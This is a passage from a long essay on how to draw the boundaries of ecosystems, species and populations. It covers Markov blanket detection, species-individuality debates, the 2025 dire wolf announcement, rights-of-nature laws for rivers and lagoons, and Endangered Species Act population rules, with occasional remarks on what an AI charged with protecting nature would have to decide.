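Supporters of the principle have replied in several ways. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, reassessed part of the critics' argument in light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools and needn't be literally true. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) argues that one can describe a thing as if it modelled its surroundings without necessarily confusing the scientific model with reality, though a careless user still could. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a different group of critics, who had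 objected that some interesting systems have no blankets. It argues that essentially all systems with enough variables have them, as long as the blankets may be "soft", or not completely sealed. Dewhurst and Baltieri, who helped write the original critique, returned to the dispute in a response to 35 commentaries. The response ended with a reflection on the indiscriminate use of both blankets and the principle.

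The replies are a fair defence of a modelling method, but they make blankets less useful for finding edges. If a blanket is a tool, somebody has to choose the model before an AI can respect the blanket. And having a soft blanket doesn't distinguish a forest from a cube of seawater if almost everything has one. The critics' objection would be much weaker if independently built models of the same forest consistently placed the edge in the same location.

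One option is to treat a blanket as a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) gives every point in space a number between 0 and 1 for how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. This could suit a forest that thins gradually into scrub.

### Letting a program look

In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), Biehl, Ikegami and Polani used an imaginary model of the whole biosphere to argue that existing methods weren't good enough to find the inside of a thing as well as its boundary. Animals move about and replace the matter they consist of, so a program can't identify an animal with a fixed set of particles or places.

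Beck and Ramstead's method, dynamic Markov blanket detection, deals with this by letting the labels change. The program receives measurements of many small parts over time and labels each part at each moment as object, boundary or environment. A part's label can't change directly from object to environment. The program also fits simple equations in which object and environment affect each other only through the boundary. It adjusts the labels and equations until they explain the data well without unnecessary complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best-scoring result.

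They tested it on four simulations: a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls), a chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, and a cell-like swarm of particles. The fuse is the closest to an ecosystem, because a flame, like a forest, lasts while its material changes. The program usually labelled the flame as the object and its front and back as the boundary. Sometimes it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but that solution scored worse.

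For Newton's cradle, the method commonly found two answers. In one, the moving balls were the object and the still ones were the environment. In the other, the still balls were the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Beck and Ramstead accept that a system can have a huge number of possible Markov blankets, and they prefer the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system. They don't claim that these labels have any deeper significance. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the method to product design, likewise notes that it finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, without guidance about what that blanket should mean.

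Choosing the most compact description makes sense for prediction, but it is a doubtful way to decide what to protect. A hundred rare plants on damp ledges hardly affect the rest of a valley, so the most compact description of the valley might leave them out.

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, proposed another method in December 2025. His *Unsupervised agent discovery* sorts variables into clusters that share a lot of information, then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a little leakage. If the test fails, the program repeats the process with fewer clusters. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke*, one aim is to help regulators detect agents without relying on what their designers say about them.

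His own simulations suggest how the method might go wrong in a forest. Agents quickly merged into one when they shared resources, and almost everything in a forest shares water and light. The method also counted separate solar panels as a single agent when they responded to the sun in the same way, so it might do the same with two distant woods that have the same seasonal rhythm. Any unmeasured common cause, such as groundwater, could put the boundary in the wrong place.

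As a shortcut, Hallgren's *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut* suggests drawing a network of variables, weighting each link by the information its two ends share, and cutting the network where the links are weakest. Hallgren says that finding this cut is the same problem as finding a Markov blanket, but the coin-toss example shows that the two can differ. In that example, the inside and the outside share no information, so the network would have no link between them except through the flux, yet the flux fails to separate them.

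No one seems to have published a test of any of these methods on a real forest, reef or lake. Zarncke writes that his method can't yet find agents in real-world data. Even a simple test would need a lot of measurements. Pearson described each spot with only four numbers, and his estimates of the nonlinear dependence used 8,000 observations at a time. An ecologist who visited a forest every month for fifty years would have 600 observations, all from the same forest and many of them similar to the previous month's.

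## Are species individuals or kinds?

A species can live in many valleys at once, so no program could find its edge by measuring one of them. If a species has a boundary, it isn't a line in space, and where it lies depends on what sort of thing a species is.

Most people treat a species as a kind, like gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever and whenever it exists. Many biologists and philosophers instead think a species is an individual. On their view, the tiger species is like a family, one particular thing with a beginning, an end and parts.

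### Why traits don't define a species

If a species is a kind in the traditional sense, all its members, and only its members, must share some essential trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why biologists don't expect to find one. Suppose every tiger so far has had a certain gene. A cub born tomorrow with a mutation in that gene would still be a tiger, so the gene can't be essential. The trait must also be missing from everything else, but related species inherit many of the same genes, and unrelated animals that live in similar ways often evolve similar parts, such as the opposable thumbs of primates and pandas.

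Every member of a species would therefore have to have the essential trait for as long as the species lasted, and no other species in the history of life could have it. That is possible but very unlikely. New species also tend to form gradually, so there is usually no generation in which the parents belong to one species and their offspring to the next.

Some philosophers still argue that species have essences. Michael Devitt argued in 2008 that shared ancestry can't by itself explain why zebras have stripes, and that something inside zebras must explain them. He is right that zebra embryos have a mechanism that makes stripes. But some zebras lack it, and it also makes stripes in cats, so it can't define a zebra.

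### One thing with many parts

The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that species are individuals. On this view, a species' name is a proper name, like "Canada". A particular tiger is a part of its species rather than an example of it, and no trait defines the whole. Ghiselin compared species to firms. A firm can replace all its staff and products and still be the same firm, while a rival that sells identical products is a different one.

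The philosopher David Hull, who had been defending the idea since 1976, gave its best-known argument in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). It goes roughly like this:

1. Species evolve by natural selection, which can make a rare trait common over many generations.
2. Selection can do this only if offspring inherit the trait.
3. Inheritance requires a physical connection between parents and offspring, because nothing reproduces at a distance.
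4. So the generations of an evolving species form an unbroken chain through space and time.
5. The members of a kind need no such connection. Gold on Earth and gold in another galaxy are both gold.
6. So a species is an individual and not a kind.

Hull thought that treating species as individuals also made sense of what biologists do. Biologists have no laws about tigers like the laws chemists have about copper, which hold everywhere. When taxonomists name a species, they attach the name to one preserved specimen, which needn't be typical. An odd specimen would be a poor choice if the name stood for a set of traits, but any member of a lineage can show which lineage the name refers to.

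In 1983 Hull imagined wild turkeys evolving into birds genetically identical to dodos. He argued that these birds would not be dodos, because they wouldn't descend from dodos.

Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, use an objection by Judith Crane to show a gap in the argument. A species may need an unbroken chain while it is evolving, but it doesn't follow that it needs one at every moment of its existence, just as a car that can run on petrol doesn't always have petrol in the tank.

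### Sets and clusters

Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that species are sets of organisms. Biologists sometimes explain a trait by its evolutionary history and sometimes by the genes and development that produce it now. So he thought that some species are sets of organisms with a common history, while others are sets of organisms with a similar structure, whatever their ancestry.

Kitcher's best example is an all-female species of whiptail lizard that arose when two other species crossed and that reproduces without mating. Suppose it died out, and the same two species later crossed again and produced indistinguishable lizards. Kitcher asked "what biological purpose would be served by distinguishing two species".

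The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that biologists don't use the word "species" for groups that share a structure but not a history. Males and tree-nesting animals are legitimate kinds in biology, but nobody calls them species. This describes taxonomy fairly, but it doesn't quite answer the lizard example. The second group of lizards would be as similar to the first as members of one species usually are to each other, and a taxonomist might well give both groups the same name.

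Richard Boyd argued that species are kinds, but without an essential trait that every member must have. On his account, a species is a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because of shared causes. Most dogs have four legs and two eyes because dogs breed with each other, develop in similar ways and face similar conditions. If you know that Lizzy is a dog, you can expect her to have four legs, but she would still be a dog if she had three.

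Boyd's view is much better than the old one, but it has trouble with differences inside a species. A caterpillar looks more like another species' caterpillar than like the butterfly it will become. A defender can include the whole life cycle and the differences between the sexes in the cluster. It is harder to explain why populations that differ in their traits, and in the causes of those traits, belong to the same species. The usual answer is shared descent. Boyd counted descent among the causes that hold a cluster together, but he made similarity the final test. His test and Hull's pick out the same groups for nearly all living animals and differ mainly on copies.

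### Three ways to count lizards

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species", of which three matter most here. Under the interbreeding definition, a species is a group whose members can breed together and have fertile young. Under the lineage definition, it is a group with a unique ancestry. Under the ecological definition, it is a group whose members share a distinct niche.

Kitcher's lizards show how much these can differ. Suppose the original cross happened twice, once in an eastern valley and once in a western one. All the eastern lizards live in grassland. In the west, some live in grassland and others have moved onto rocks, where they hunt different insects.

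| Definition | Species among the lizards |
|---|---|
| Interbreeding | none, because these lizards don't mate |
| Lineage | two: eastern lizards and western lizards |
| Ecological role | two: grassland lizards (from both valleys) and rock lizards |

If a fire killed every lizard in the eastern valley, a species would go extinct under the lineage definition but not under the ecological one. If the rock lizards died instead, it would be the other way round. Someone who instructed an AI to prevent extinctions would have to choose between the two definitions.

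The lizards are an unusual case, but asexual reproduction is common in plants, fungi and bacteria. Under the interbreeding definition, most organisms therefore belong to no species.

Conservation funding also influences which definition of species biologists choose. Lineage definitions usually produce a longer list of species, and some conservation biologists reject them because limited funds would have to cover the whole list. Others have favoured definitions that raise a population to species rank, since that rank attracts attention and resources. Both tactics are reasonable, but neither helps to show where one species ends and another begins.

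### A boundary made of descent

On the individual view, time and ancestry set a species' boundary. A species begins when a lineage splits from its relatives and ends when its last organism dies. In between, an animal belongs to the species because its parents did. A tiger in a Berlin zoo is therefore part of the tiger species, while a leopard in the next cage is not.

Genes can move between species, which is the nearest thing to leakage across this boundary. A little of this does no obvious harm. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa, for instance, have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. But enough of it can end a species. In the American West, wildlife managers stocked many rivers with rainbow trout for anglers, and these bred with the native cutthroat trout until some rivers held mostly hybrids. Each hybrid may be healthy. Interbreeding is thus another way to lose a species without harming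 any of its members, and an AI that respected only the boundaries of individual fish could cause it.

Ring species blur the boundary further. Greenish warblers live in forests around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but in Siberia, where the two ends of the ring overlap, the birds mostly don't. If interbreeding puts two populations in one species, then each population belongs with its neighbour all the way round, yet the two at the ends don't belong together. (Genetic work from 2014 found that the ring had broken at times in the past and that the two ends had exchanged some genes, so the real birds are a less tidy example than textbooks suggest.)

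Someone who thinks species are individuals can reply that a ring species is one individual partway through dividing. The boundaries between organisms can be vague in the same way. When a strawberry plant's runner takes root, for a while there is no good answer to whether there are one or two plants. So a blurred edge doesn't refute the view, but it does mean nobody should expect an exact count.

### What holds a species together

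The parts of a firm work together, and the parts of a dog do so even more closely, but the members of an asexual species only have an ancestor in common. Sexual species seem more unified because their members exchange genes, but in 1969 Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven questioned how much this matters. They argued that pollen and animals usually don't travel far, and that many populations stay alike even though they hardly ever exchange genes. They thought this was mainly because the populations face similar natural selection. If so, a widespread species is less like one firm than like several that sell the same product because their customers want the same thing.

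Carrie Morjan and Loren Rieseberg replied in 2004 that very little movement may be enough to spread useful genes. Suppose one copy of a useful gene variant reaches an isolated population in each generation and gives its carriers 5% more offspring. By a standard approximation, each new copy's chance of taking hold is about twice its advantage, or 10%. Most copies disappear by chance, but on average one takes hold within about ten generations, and selection then spreads it. So few migrants wouldn't stop the population from keeping variants that suit local conditions. A species could therefore share its most useful genes while still varying a great deal from place to place.

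Some populations of a species do not interbreed at all. The sea has cut off Sumatra's tigers from those on the mainland since about the end of the last ice age, and some taxonomists have classed them as a separate species.

Matthew Barker suggested in 2019 that feedback unites a species. In one South American plant, selection favoured a flower colour that attracts pollinators. More pollinators carried the plant's genes to more populations, which tied those populations more closely together. If such feedback is common, some species have a degree of closure, because the processes that hold them together support each other. This hypothesis still needs evidence.

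For now, there is a good case that species are individuals in the sense of historical things with a beginning and an end. The evidence that they are integrated wholes is much weaker and probably varies from one species to another.

### The dire wolves of 2025

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a predator that died out in the Americas some 12,000 years ago. It had edited grey wolf cells to give them some of the dire wolf's traits and produced three pups. The two species are not close relatives. Live Science's *Colossal's de-extincted 'dire wolf' isn't a dire wolf* puts the split between their lines at roughly 6 million years ago.

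Colossal reported making 20 edits and estimated that the two genomes were 99.5% identical. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the remaining 0.5% is about 12 million letters, and 20 edits leave nearly all of that difference in place.

*Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), a statement by the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, an international body of experts on wild dogs, rejected the announcement eleven days later. The group wrote that the pups are neither dire wolves nor proxies, which are substitutes that could fill an extinct animal's role in an ecosystem. It saw no evidence that they resembled dire wolves more than grey wolves, and the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct. Colossal's *IUCN SSC Alignment* describes the work as both de-extinction and a proxy project, and argues that it fits the IUCN's principles for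 such projects. Philip Seddon, who chaired the group that devised those principles, disagreed and told the Science Media Centre that extinction is, for now, still permanent.

The pups don't count as dire wolves on any account of species, so they are a poor test of which account is right. They lack most of the dire wolf's traits, which rules them out on both the old view and Boyd's. They descend from grey wolves and could presumably breed with them. They also have no ecological role, since they live in an enclosure and their keepers feed them by hand.

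A complete copy would be a better test. Suppose someone edited all 12 million letters and raised a healthy pack. If traits make the species, these animals would be dire wolves, and the extinction would have been temporary. On Boyd's account, they would probably be dire wolves too, once the pack was breeding and keeping its traits together. On Hull's view, they would not be dire wolves because, like the turkeys' dodos, they would have the right traits but the wrong ancestors.

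Slater and Clatterbuck think this dismisses revival too quickly. Hull's turkeys would match dodos by coincidence, whereas the editors would have copied the DNA sequences from the remains of real dire wolves. They also point out that researchers have grown fertile plants from fruit tissue that spent 30,000 years in Siberian permafrost. If that had been the last tissue of its species, it would be odd to say that the plants belonged to a new species.

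The plant case is easier than the wolf case because the frozen tissue physically linked the old plants to the new ones. Hull could treat the freezing as a long dormancy. A gene sequence that has passed through a computer into another animal's cell is a much weaker link, and it is unclear whether that counts as descent. So copying a species' traits doesn't bring back the same individual, but regrowing it from its own living remains might. Most people would say that a watch taken apart and reassembled is the same watch, so Ghiselin went too far when he wrote in 1997 that a species can never return simply because individuals can't.

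Beth Shapiro, who later became Colossal's chief scientist, wrote in her 2015 book *How to Clone a Mammoth* that a revived species wouldn't be the same as the original. She said she didn't care, because the aim was to restore lost interactions in ecosystems. That is a sensible aim, but Colossal's three wolves don't advance it, because they are fed by hand.

Slater and Clatterbuck mostly defend the possibility of reviving extinct species, but they worry that if revival became easy, people might treat species as a renewable resource and stop protecting their habitats. An AI that had stored a plant's genome could treat the death of the last plant as a temporary loss. Slater and Clatterbuck compare a revived species to a perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* made after the original had burned. The replica would be just as pleasant to look at, but Leonardo wouldn't have painted it. The comparison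 will persuade only people who value a species partly for its history. A farmer who replants potatoes from a seed vault after a blight has little reason to care whether they are the old species or a perfect copy.

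## Where the law draws the line around a river, a lagoon or a population

Whatever a species is, a government that wants to protect one has to decide which animals its law covers. It also has to decide what counts as part of a river whose banks move, or of a lagoon that takes in water through the ground. A farmer or a power company needs to know whether the law applies to a particular field or dam.

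Several countries have made natural places legal persons, which can hold rights and go to court through a representative. Lawmakers and judges have defined the boundaries of these places mainly by a map, a watershed, a list of parts or a general description. Many laws combine these methods.

### A river without its water

The Whanganui River runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Whanganui iwi, the Māori tribes of the river, regard it as an ancestor. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *New Zealand Legislation* reports that their lead negotiator, Gerrard Albert, said they wanted the law to treat the river "as an indivisible whole" rather than as something to own and manage.

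New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* adopted much of this language. It made the river a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, and described it as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, including its "physical and metaphysical elements".

A surveyor couldn't do much with that description, so Parliament added a list of parts:

- the main body of water, from the headwaters to the mouth;
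- every tributary, stream and other natural watercourse that flows into it;
- the lakes and wetlands that connect with any of these, and the streams that feed them;
- the beds of all of them.

A stream counts even if it flows for only part of the year. The bed is the land that the river covers "at its fullest flow without overtopping its banks", together with the soil underneath, the plants attached to it and the space above. The boundary therefore stays the same when the river floods a meadow or its channel dries up in summer.

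The hillsides are not part of the river, but Parliament also adopted a survey plan of the whole catchment, the land that drains into it. When an activity in the catchment affects the river, officials making decisions under certain other laws must take the river's status into account. The law therefore draws a second line around the land from which people can most easily damage the river. This outer line is much weaker than the one around the river, because officials keep their discretion.

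The river owns even less. Parliament gave Te Awa Tupua only the parts of the bed owned by the Crown, the New Zealand state, and excluded roads, railways, structures and the coastal stretch of bed. For this purpose it used a second definition of the river, which leaves out lakes. Private owners kept their stretches of bed, though they can agree to transfer them.

Te Awa Tupua doesn't own the water either, or the fish. People don't need consent from the river's representatives to take, dam or divert the water, although the authority that grants permits may treat the representatives as an affected party. Existing permits stayed in force. According to the Māori Affairs Committee's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, a parliamentary report on the draft law, the iwi's historical grievances included the Crown's diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power. An AI that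 respected only what the river owns could also divert the headwaters, as long as it didn't touch the riverbed.

Parliament dealt more neatly with the river's movement. Under old common-law rules, a property line along a river generally moves with the bank if the bank shifts gradually, but stays put if the river suddenly cuts a new channel. The Act keeps those rules where they already applied. When the river naturally moves onto certain kinds of Crown land, that land now automatically becomes Te Awa Tupua's. Crown land that the river abandons goes back to the Crown, unless another rule already settles who owns it. A fixed procedure for locating a moving edge would suit many things in nature better than a fixed line.

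People also disputed the list of parts. Four clans of a neighbouring iwi, Ngāti Maniapoto, complained in 2014 that the settlement covered offshoots of the river that they alone managed, and that they had given nobody a mandate to include them. Their trust board also feared losing riverbed that it hoped to negotiate over later. The Māori Affairs Committee replied that only Crown land would pass to the river automatically, and that the bill left Ngāti Maniapoto's own claims open. This answers the worry about property reasonably well, but not the complaint that a river treated as indivisible for one people included streams that belonged to another.

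### A forest on a map

Te Urewera is a large area of forested hills and the homeland of the Tūhoe people. It was a national park until the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera Act 2014* made it a legal entity. Parliament listed the first parcels of Te Urewera's land in a schedule, but defined the land as whatever is held in its name at the time, so whether a tree is inside Te Urewera depends on who owns the ground it stands on.

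Law draws the clearest boundaries of the four methods, but they often have little to do with the forest. According to a New Zealand Parliament (2014) report on the bill, Parliament left Onepoto, a former military reserve, out of Te Urewera so that the Crown could still offer the land in a future settlement with another group, Ngāti Ruapani. Parliament also moved Te Whāiti, about 594 hectares, into a neighbouring conservation park. The mountain Tāwhiuau Maunga now belongs in law to Tangiharuru, an ancestor of the Ngāti Manawa people. It is not part of Te Urewera, although the managers must treat it as if it were, and the trees are the same on both sides of the legal boundary.

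Te Urewera's boundary is hard to move because only an Act of Parliament can take land out. The board that runs Te Urewera can recommend a removal for only a few reasons, such as a new road or a small adjustment to follow "natural boundaries" more closely. A logging company would need to persuade far more people than it would if a local council could redraw the reserve.

A legal boundary can also enclose things the law doesn't protect. One of the Act's principles is that managers should, as far as possible, preserve native wildlife and exterminate introduced plants and animals. Possums are introduced, so they are targets even when they live inside Te Urewera. A test based only on strong interactions would protect both the ash wood and its fungus. The Act avoids that problem by adding a judgement about what belongs there.

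### Everything uphill

A boundary drawn at a lagoon's shore would leave out most of what damages the lagoon. The Mar Menor, in south-eastern Spain, covers 135 square kilometres and averages only 4 metres deep. A 22-kilometre sandbar, cut by five channels, separates it from the Mediterranean. Much of the pollution comes from farmland inland of the lagoon.

Spain's parliament therefore gave legal personality to the lagoon together with its basin. The law, *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre, para el reconocimiento de personalidad jurídica* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022), describes the basin as a great sloping plain of 1,600 square kilometres, names the ranges of hills that enclose it, and includes the gullies, channels and wetlands that drain it. The legal person covers 1,735 square kilometres, nearly thirteen times the lagoon's 135.

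A watershed is a good compromise between a natural line and an agreed one. Rain on one side of a ridge runs towards the lagoon and rain on the other side runs elsewhere, so a surveyor can find the edge without asking anyone what they value. Groundwater doesn't always follow the ridges, so the law adds four layers of aquifer that "can affect the ecological stability" of the lagoon. This is a causal test, similar to those philosophers have proposed for ecological individuals, and a hydrologist has to apply it.

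The watershed still leaves out some important causes. Farmers on the plain irrigate partly with water brought by canal from the Tagus, which flows into the Atlantic. A decision about that water made hundreds of kilometres away can therefore change how much fertiliser washes into the Mar Menor. The lagoon's eels also breed far out in the Atlantic, beyond any boundary Spain could draw.

Colombia's Corte Constitucional, in *Sentencia T-622/16* (2016), used a similar method for the Atrato, a river that illegal mining had badly polluted. The order recognises "the Atrato River, its basin and tributaries" as a holder of rights (quoted in Llinás Restrepo, 2020; in translation). The basin covers about 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland, and contains towns, farms and the mines.

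People live inside a boundary this wide, so a rule against crossing it would be absurd. The law has to protect the river almost entirely by specifying which activities harm it. The law in Toledo, Ohio, failed to do this.

### The lake that failed in court

For nearly three days in August 2014, Toledo told its residents not to drink the tap water, because pollution in Lake Erie had made it toxic. Campaigners then collected more than ten thousand signatures for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, and in February 2019 about 60% of voters in a low-turnout election added it to the city's charter. The bill gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". Any resident could sue to enforce it, and businesses that violated it faced a fine.

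A farm partnership sued the next day. A year later, Judge Jack Zouhary struck down the whole measure in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020). Under the US Constitution, a law is void if ordinary people have to guess what it means. Zouhary found no guidance on what conduct would infringe the lake's right to flourish. Spreading a little fertiliser, catching fish, pulling up weeds or removing an invasive species might infringe it.

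Zouhary objected that nobody could tell what the measure's rights forbade. He did not complain about where the watershed ended, and the measure would have had the same problem if it had covered a pond with a clear edge.

The lake's size did matter to a separate argument, that Toledo had exceeded its authority. Under Ohio law a city may govern only its own affairs, and Lake Erie borders four US states and Canada. Toledo had tried to override state law to protect a lake that lay mostly outside its jurisdiction. Whoever draws a boundary needs authority over what is inside it, and large ecosystems often extend beyond any one authority.

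Zouhary thought Toledo could probably have passed a valid law against water pollution. He gave the example of Madison, Wisconsin, which restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus within the city limits in 2004 and successfully defended the ordinance against a similar lawsuit. A farmer can check whether a bag of fertiliser contains phosphorus. This approach is close to the view that an AI should protect measured conditions, and it doesn't require deciding where the lake ends.

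The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Rights of Nature*, an overview from Oxford, contrasts broad rights for all of nature, which risk being vague, with laws about particular places, which are clearer but harder to extend. The Lake Erie law doesn't fit this contrast well, because it covered one particular place and a court still struck it down as too vague.

Article 2 of Spain's law has almost the same list as Toledo's measure, which covered water features, communities of organisms, soil, and land and water "sub ecosystems". The law also gives the Mar Menor a right to exist and to evolve naturally. Fifty-two members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox challenged it, partly because they thought these rights were vague. Spain's Tribunal Constitucional upheld the law in *Sentencia 142/2024* (2024).

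The Spanish judges declined to examine the complaint that the rights were unclear, calling it hypothetical. They reasoned that Article 2 only declares rights, and that a court deciding whether someone has violated them must look to the rest of the law, including the ordinary rules on crime and pollution. Five of the twelve judges dissented. They thought the content of the rights was imprecise, and pointed out that the law doesn't settle whether the lagoon is a public or a private legal person.

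The Spanish law defines its rights a little more fully than Toledo's did. It defines protection as limiting or stopping activities that put the ecosystem at risk. But it defines the right to exist as respect for a natural order or "ecological law" that governs the lagoon and keeps it in balance. This idea is closer to Clements than to most modern ecology, and a judge applying it would first need to find out whether such an order exists.

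### Every river in the country

The loosest method is to name a kind of thing and leave the details for later. In 2019 the High Court of Bangladesh heard a case about illegal building that was filling in the Turag, a river near Dhaka. The court declared the Turag and every other river in the country legal persons.

The ruling's general description protects rivers that no campaigner has heard of, which a list of named places can't do. But somebody still has to decide what a river is. In a delta, channels split, silt up and join again, and a river may be hard to tell from a canal or a seasonal creek. Bangladesh's water board had counted 405 rivers, but in 2023 the country's river commission published a list of 1,008. The general description had only delayed the work of making a list. More than fifty of these rivers flow in from India, where the ruling has no force.

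Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole, and courts there have had to work out case by case which forest or river is at stake. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery reports that a Rights of Nature Bill reached Britain's House of Lords in June 2026.

The methods give different answers about a farm field uphill from the water.

| Method | Example | Is the field inside? | Some of what stays outside |
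|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Te Urewera | only if Te Urewera owns it | similar forest with another owner |
| Watershed | Mar Menor | yes, if it lies in the basin | the open sea; the source of imported water |
| List of parts | Whanganui | no, but a natural stream across it may be | the hillsides; ownership of the water |
| General description | rivers of Bangladesh | a court or official has to decide | the stretches in India |

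A boundary drawn on a map is the easiest to apply, but it is the worst at covering harm that begins outside it. A watershed boundary covers much more of that harm, but also a great deal of ordinary activity. For a river, the Whanganui's combination of a list of the river's parts and a mapped catchment seems best, although Parliament weakened it by leaving out the water.

### Part of a species

None of these methods works for animals that travel. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species and subspecies wherever they live in the country. Since 1978 it has covered any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species that "interbreeds when mature", so the government can protect a population that is disappearing in one region even if the species is common elsewhere.

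Congress didn't say what makes a population distinct. In 1996 the two agencies that apply the Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, adopted two tests.

The first test is *discreteness*. A population passes if physical, physiological, ecological or behavioural factors markedly separate it from others of its kind. It can also pass if an international border divides it from the rest and the two countries manage the animals or their habitat in significantly different ways. Canada lynx in the United States qualified because of the border, even though lynx cross it.

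The second test is *significance*, meaning the population's importance to the species or subspecies as a whole. The agencies look for evidence such as an unusual habitat, marked genetic differences, a large gap that the population's loss would leave in the range, or its status as the only natural population left. They ask whether a population is in danger only if it passes both tests.

Discreteness is a question about edges, much like the question of where interactions weaken. Significance depends on whether losing the population would matter to the species. A population can therefore be completely separate from its neighbours and still get no protection because biologists don't think its loss would matter.

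The provision also leaves out plants and invertebrates. If a beetle or an orchid is dying out in one state and thriving in the next, the Act can't protect just the first population unless taxonomists class it as a subspecies.

### Killer whales, twice

The Southern Resident killer whales spend much of the year around Puget Sound, near Seattle, and eat mainly salmon. Their number fell by nearly a fifth between 1996 and 2001, to about 80. Conservation groups asked the National Marine Fisheries Service to list them under the Endangered Species Act.

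In 2002 the Service found that the Southern Residents passed the first test, because they live in stable family groups and rarely, if ever, breed with other killer whales. They failed the second because the Service compared them with the whole species, and taxonomists at the time put all the world's killer whales in one species. Other killer whales, which hunt seals, already used the same waters. The Service therefore reasoned that if the Southern Residents died out, Puget Sound would still have killer whales and the species' range would have no significant gap.

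In 2003 a federal judge ruled that the Service couldn't rely on classifying all killer whales as one group, because its own scientists thought that was probably wrong. The judge told the Service to decide again.

This time the scientists compared the Southern Residents with the fish-eating "resident" whales of the North Pacific, which they treated as an unnamed subspecies. The population passed easily because it differed genetically from the other residents and was the only one to spend much time off Washington, Oregon and California, where its loss would leave a large gap. The Service listed it as endangered in 2005.

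The whales were as clearly separate from other groups in 2002 as in 2005, but the agency had changed the larger group against which it measured their importance. That larger group depended on how biologists divide up killer whales.

### Salmon from a hatchery

Salmon need finer distinctions, because most return to breed in the stream where they hatched. Each river can therefore have its own partly separate population, and protecting all of them individually would be unmanageable. In 1991 Robin Waples, a geneticist at the National Marine Fisheries Service, proposed a way of grouping them. An "evolutionarily significant unit" is a population or group of populations that meets two conditions:

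1. It is substantially isolated in reproduction from other populations of the species.
2. It is an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy.

The isolation needn't be complete, but it has to be strong enough for important differences to build up. One question under the second condition is whether the fish have adapted to an unusual environment. The Service adopted the idea that year and has since treated each such unit of Pacific salmon as a distinct population segment.

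Hatcheries made it harder to define a salmon population. Their staff take eggs from salmon, raise the young in tanks and release them, often into the same river. In 1998 the National Marine Fisheries Service listed the coho salmon of the Oregon coast as threatened. It had concluded that several hatchery stocks belonged to the same unit as the wild fish, but it listed only fish that had hatched in the wild.

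The Alsea Valley Alliance, a local group, sued, and in September 2001 a federal judge, Michael Hogan, ruled in its favour. He reasoned that Congress had allowed the Service to list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, but nothing smaller. Once the Service had put hatchery fish inside the unit, it couldn't protect only some of the unit's members. Otherwise, two genetically identical coho could swim side by side and only one would be protected.

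Hogan reasoned that a boundary has to apply the same way to every fish inside it. The Service could have drawn the unit more narrowly, if the biology supported it, or listed everything in it. He didn't decide that hatchery fish count just as much as wild ones, though many people read the ruling that way.

The practical question was how to count hatchery fish. Suppose a river has 500 wild coho and 4,500 from a hatchery. The total of 5,000 looks healthy, but if the hatchery loses its funding, the population could fall by 90% within a few years.

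In 2005 the Service separated the question of which fish belong to a unit from the question of whether the unit is in danger. A hatchery stock belongs if it has diverged from the local wild fish no more than populations within the unit normally differ from each other. But when the Service judges whether the unit is in danger, it considers what the hatchery fish contribute to self-sustaining wild populations. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 2009. For threatened units, the Service also generally lets people catch hatchery fish that the hatchery has marked by clipping off the small adipose fin. The Service could no longer draw a unit's boundary between wild and hatchery fish, so it put a similar distinction into the rules that apply within the unit.

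(Hogan also set aside the 1998 listing of the Oregon coast coho, which took effect in 2004, when an appeals court dismissed the appeal. The Service proposed to list them again, withdrew the proposal in 2006 because it no longer thought them at enough risk, and finally relisted them in 2008 after another lawsuit.)

Steelhead show that where the law separates populations can depend as much on the test used as on the fish. Steelhead are rainbow trout that go to sea, and they sometimes breed with rainbow trout that stay in the river. Under Waples's first condition, the two tend to belong together. In 2006 the Service switched to the 1996 tests for steelhead, under which differences in body and behaviour are enough for separation, and listed steelhead without the river trout. Irrigation districts in California objected that a segment which "interbreeds when mature" must include every fish that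 interbreeds, but the courts sided with the Service.

All these lines are drawn around animals rather than their habitat, which the Act covers in other ways. Officials can designate critical habitat, and a long-standing regulation counts destroying habitat as harm if it actually kills or injures protected animals. In April 2025 the two agencies proposed to delete that regulation's definition of harm. The definition never applied to plants, so it would not have protected the bare ground that the hundred plants on their ledges needed for seedlings.

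### Wolves across a highway

Wolves roam so far that the agencies have sometimes used roads as boundaries for their populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service drew a Northern Rocky Mountain segment that covers all of Montana, Idaho and Wyoming and parts of three neighbouring states. In Oregon and Washington, its western edge follows highways. After a court restored federal protection to wolves in most of the rest of the country in 2022, a wolf that crossed those highways westwards became protected.

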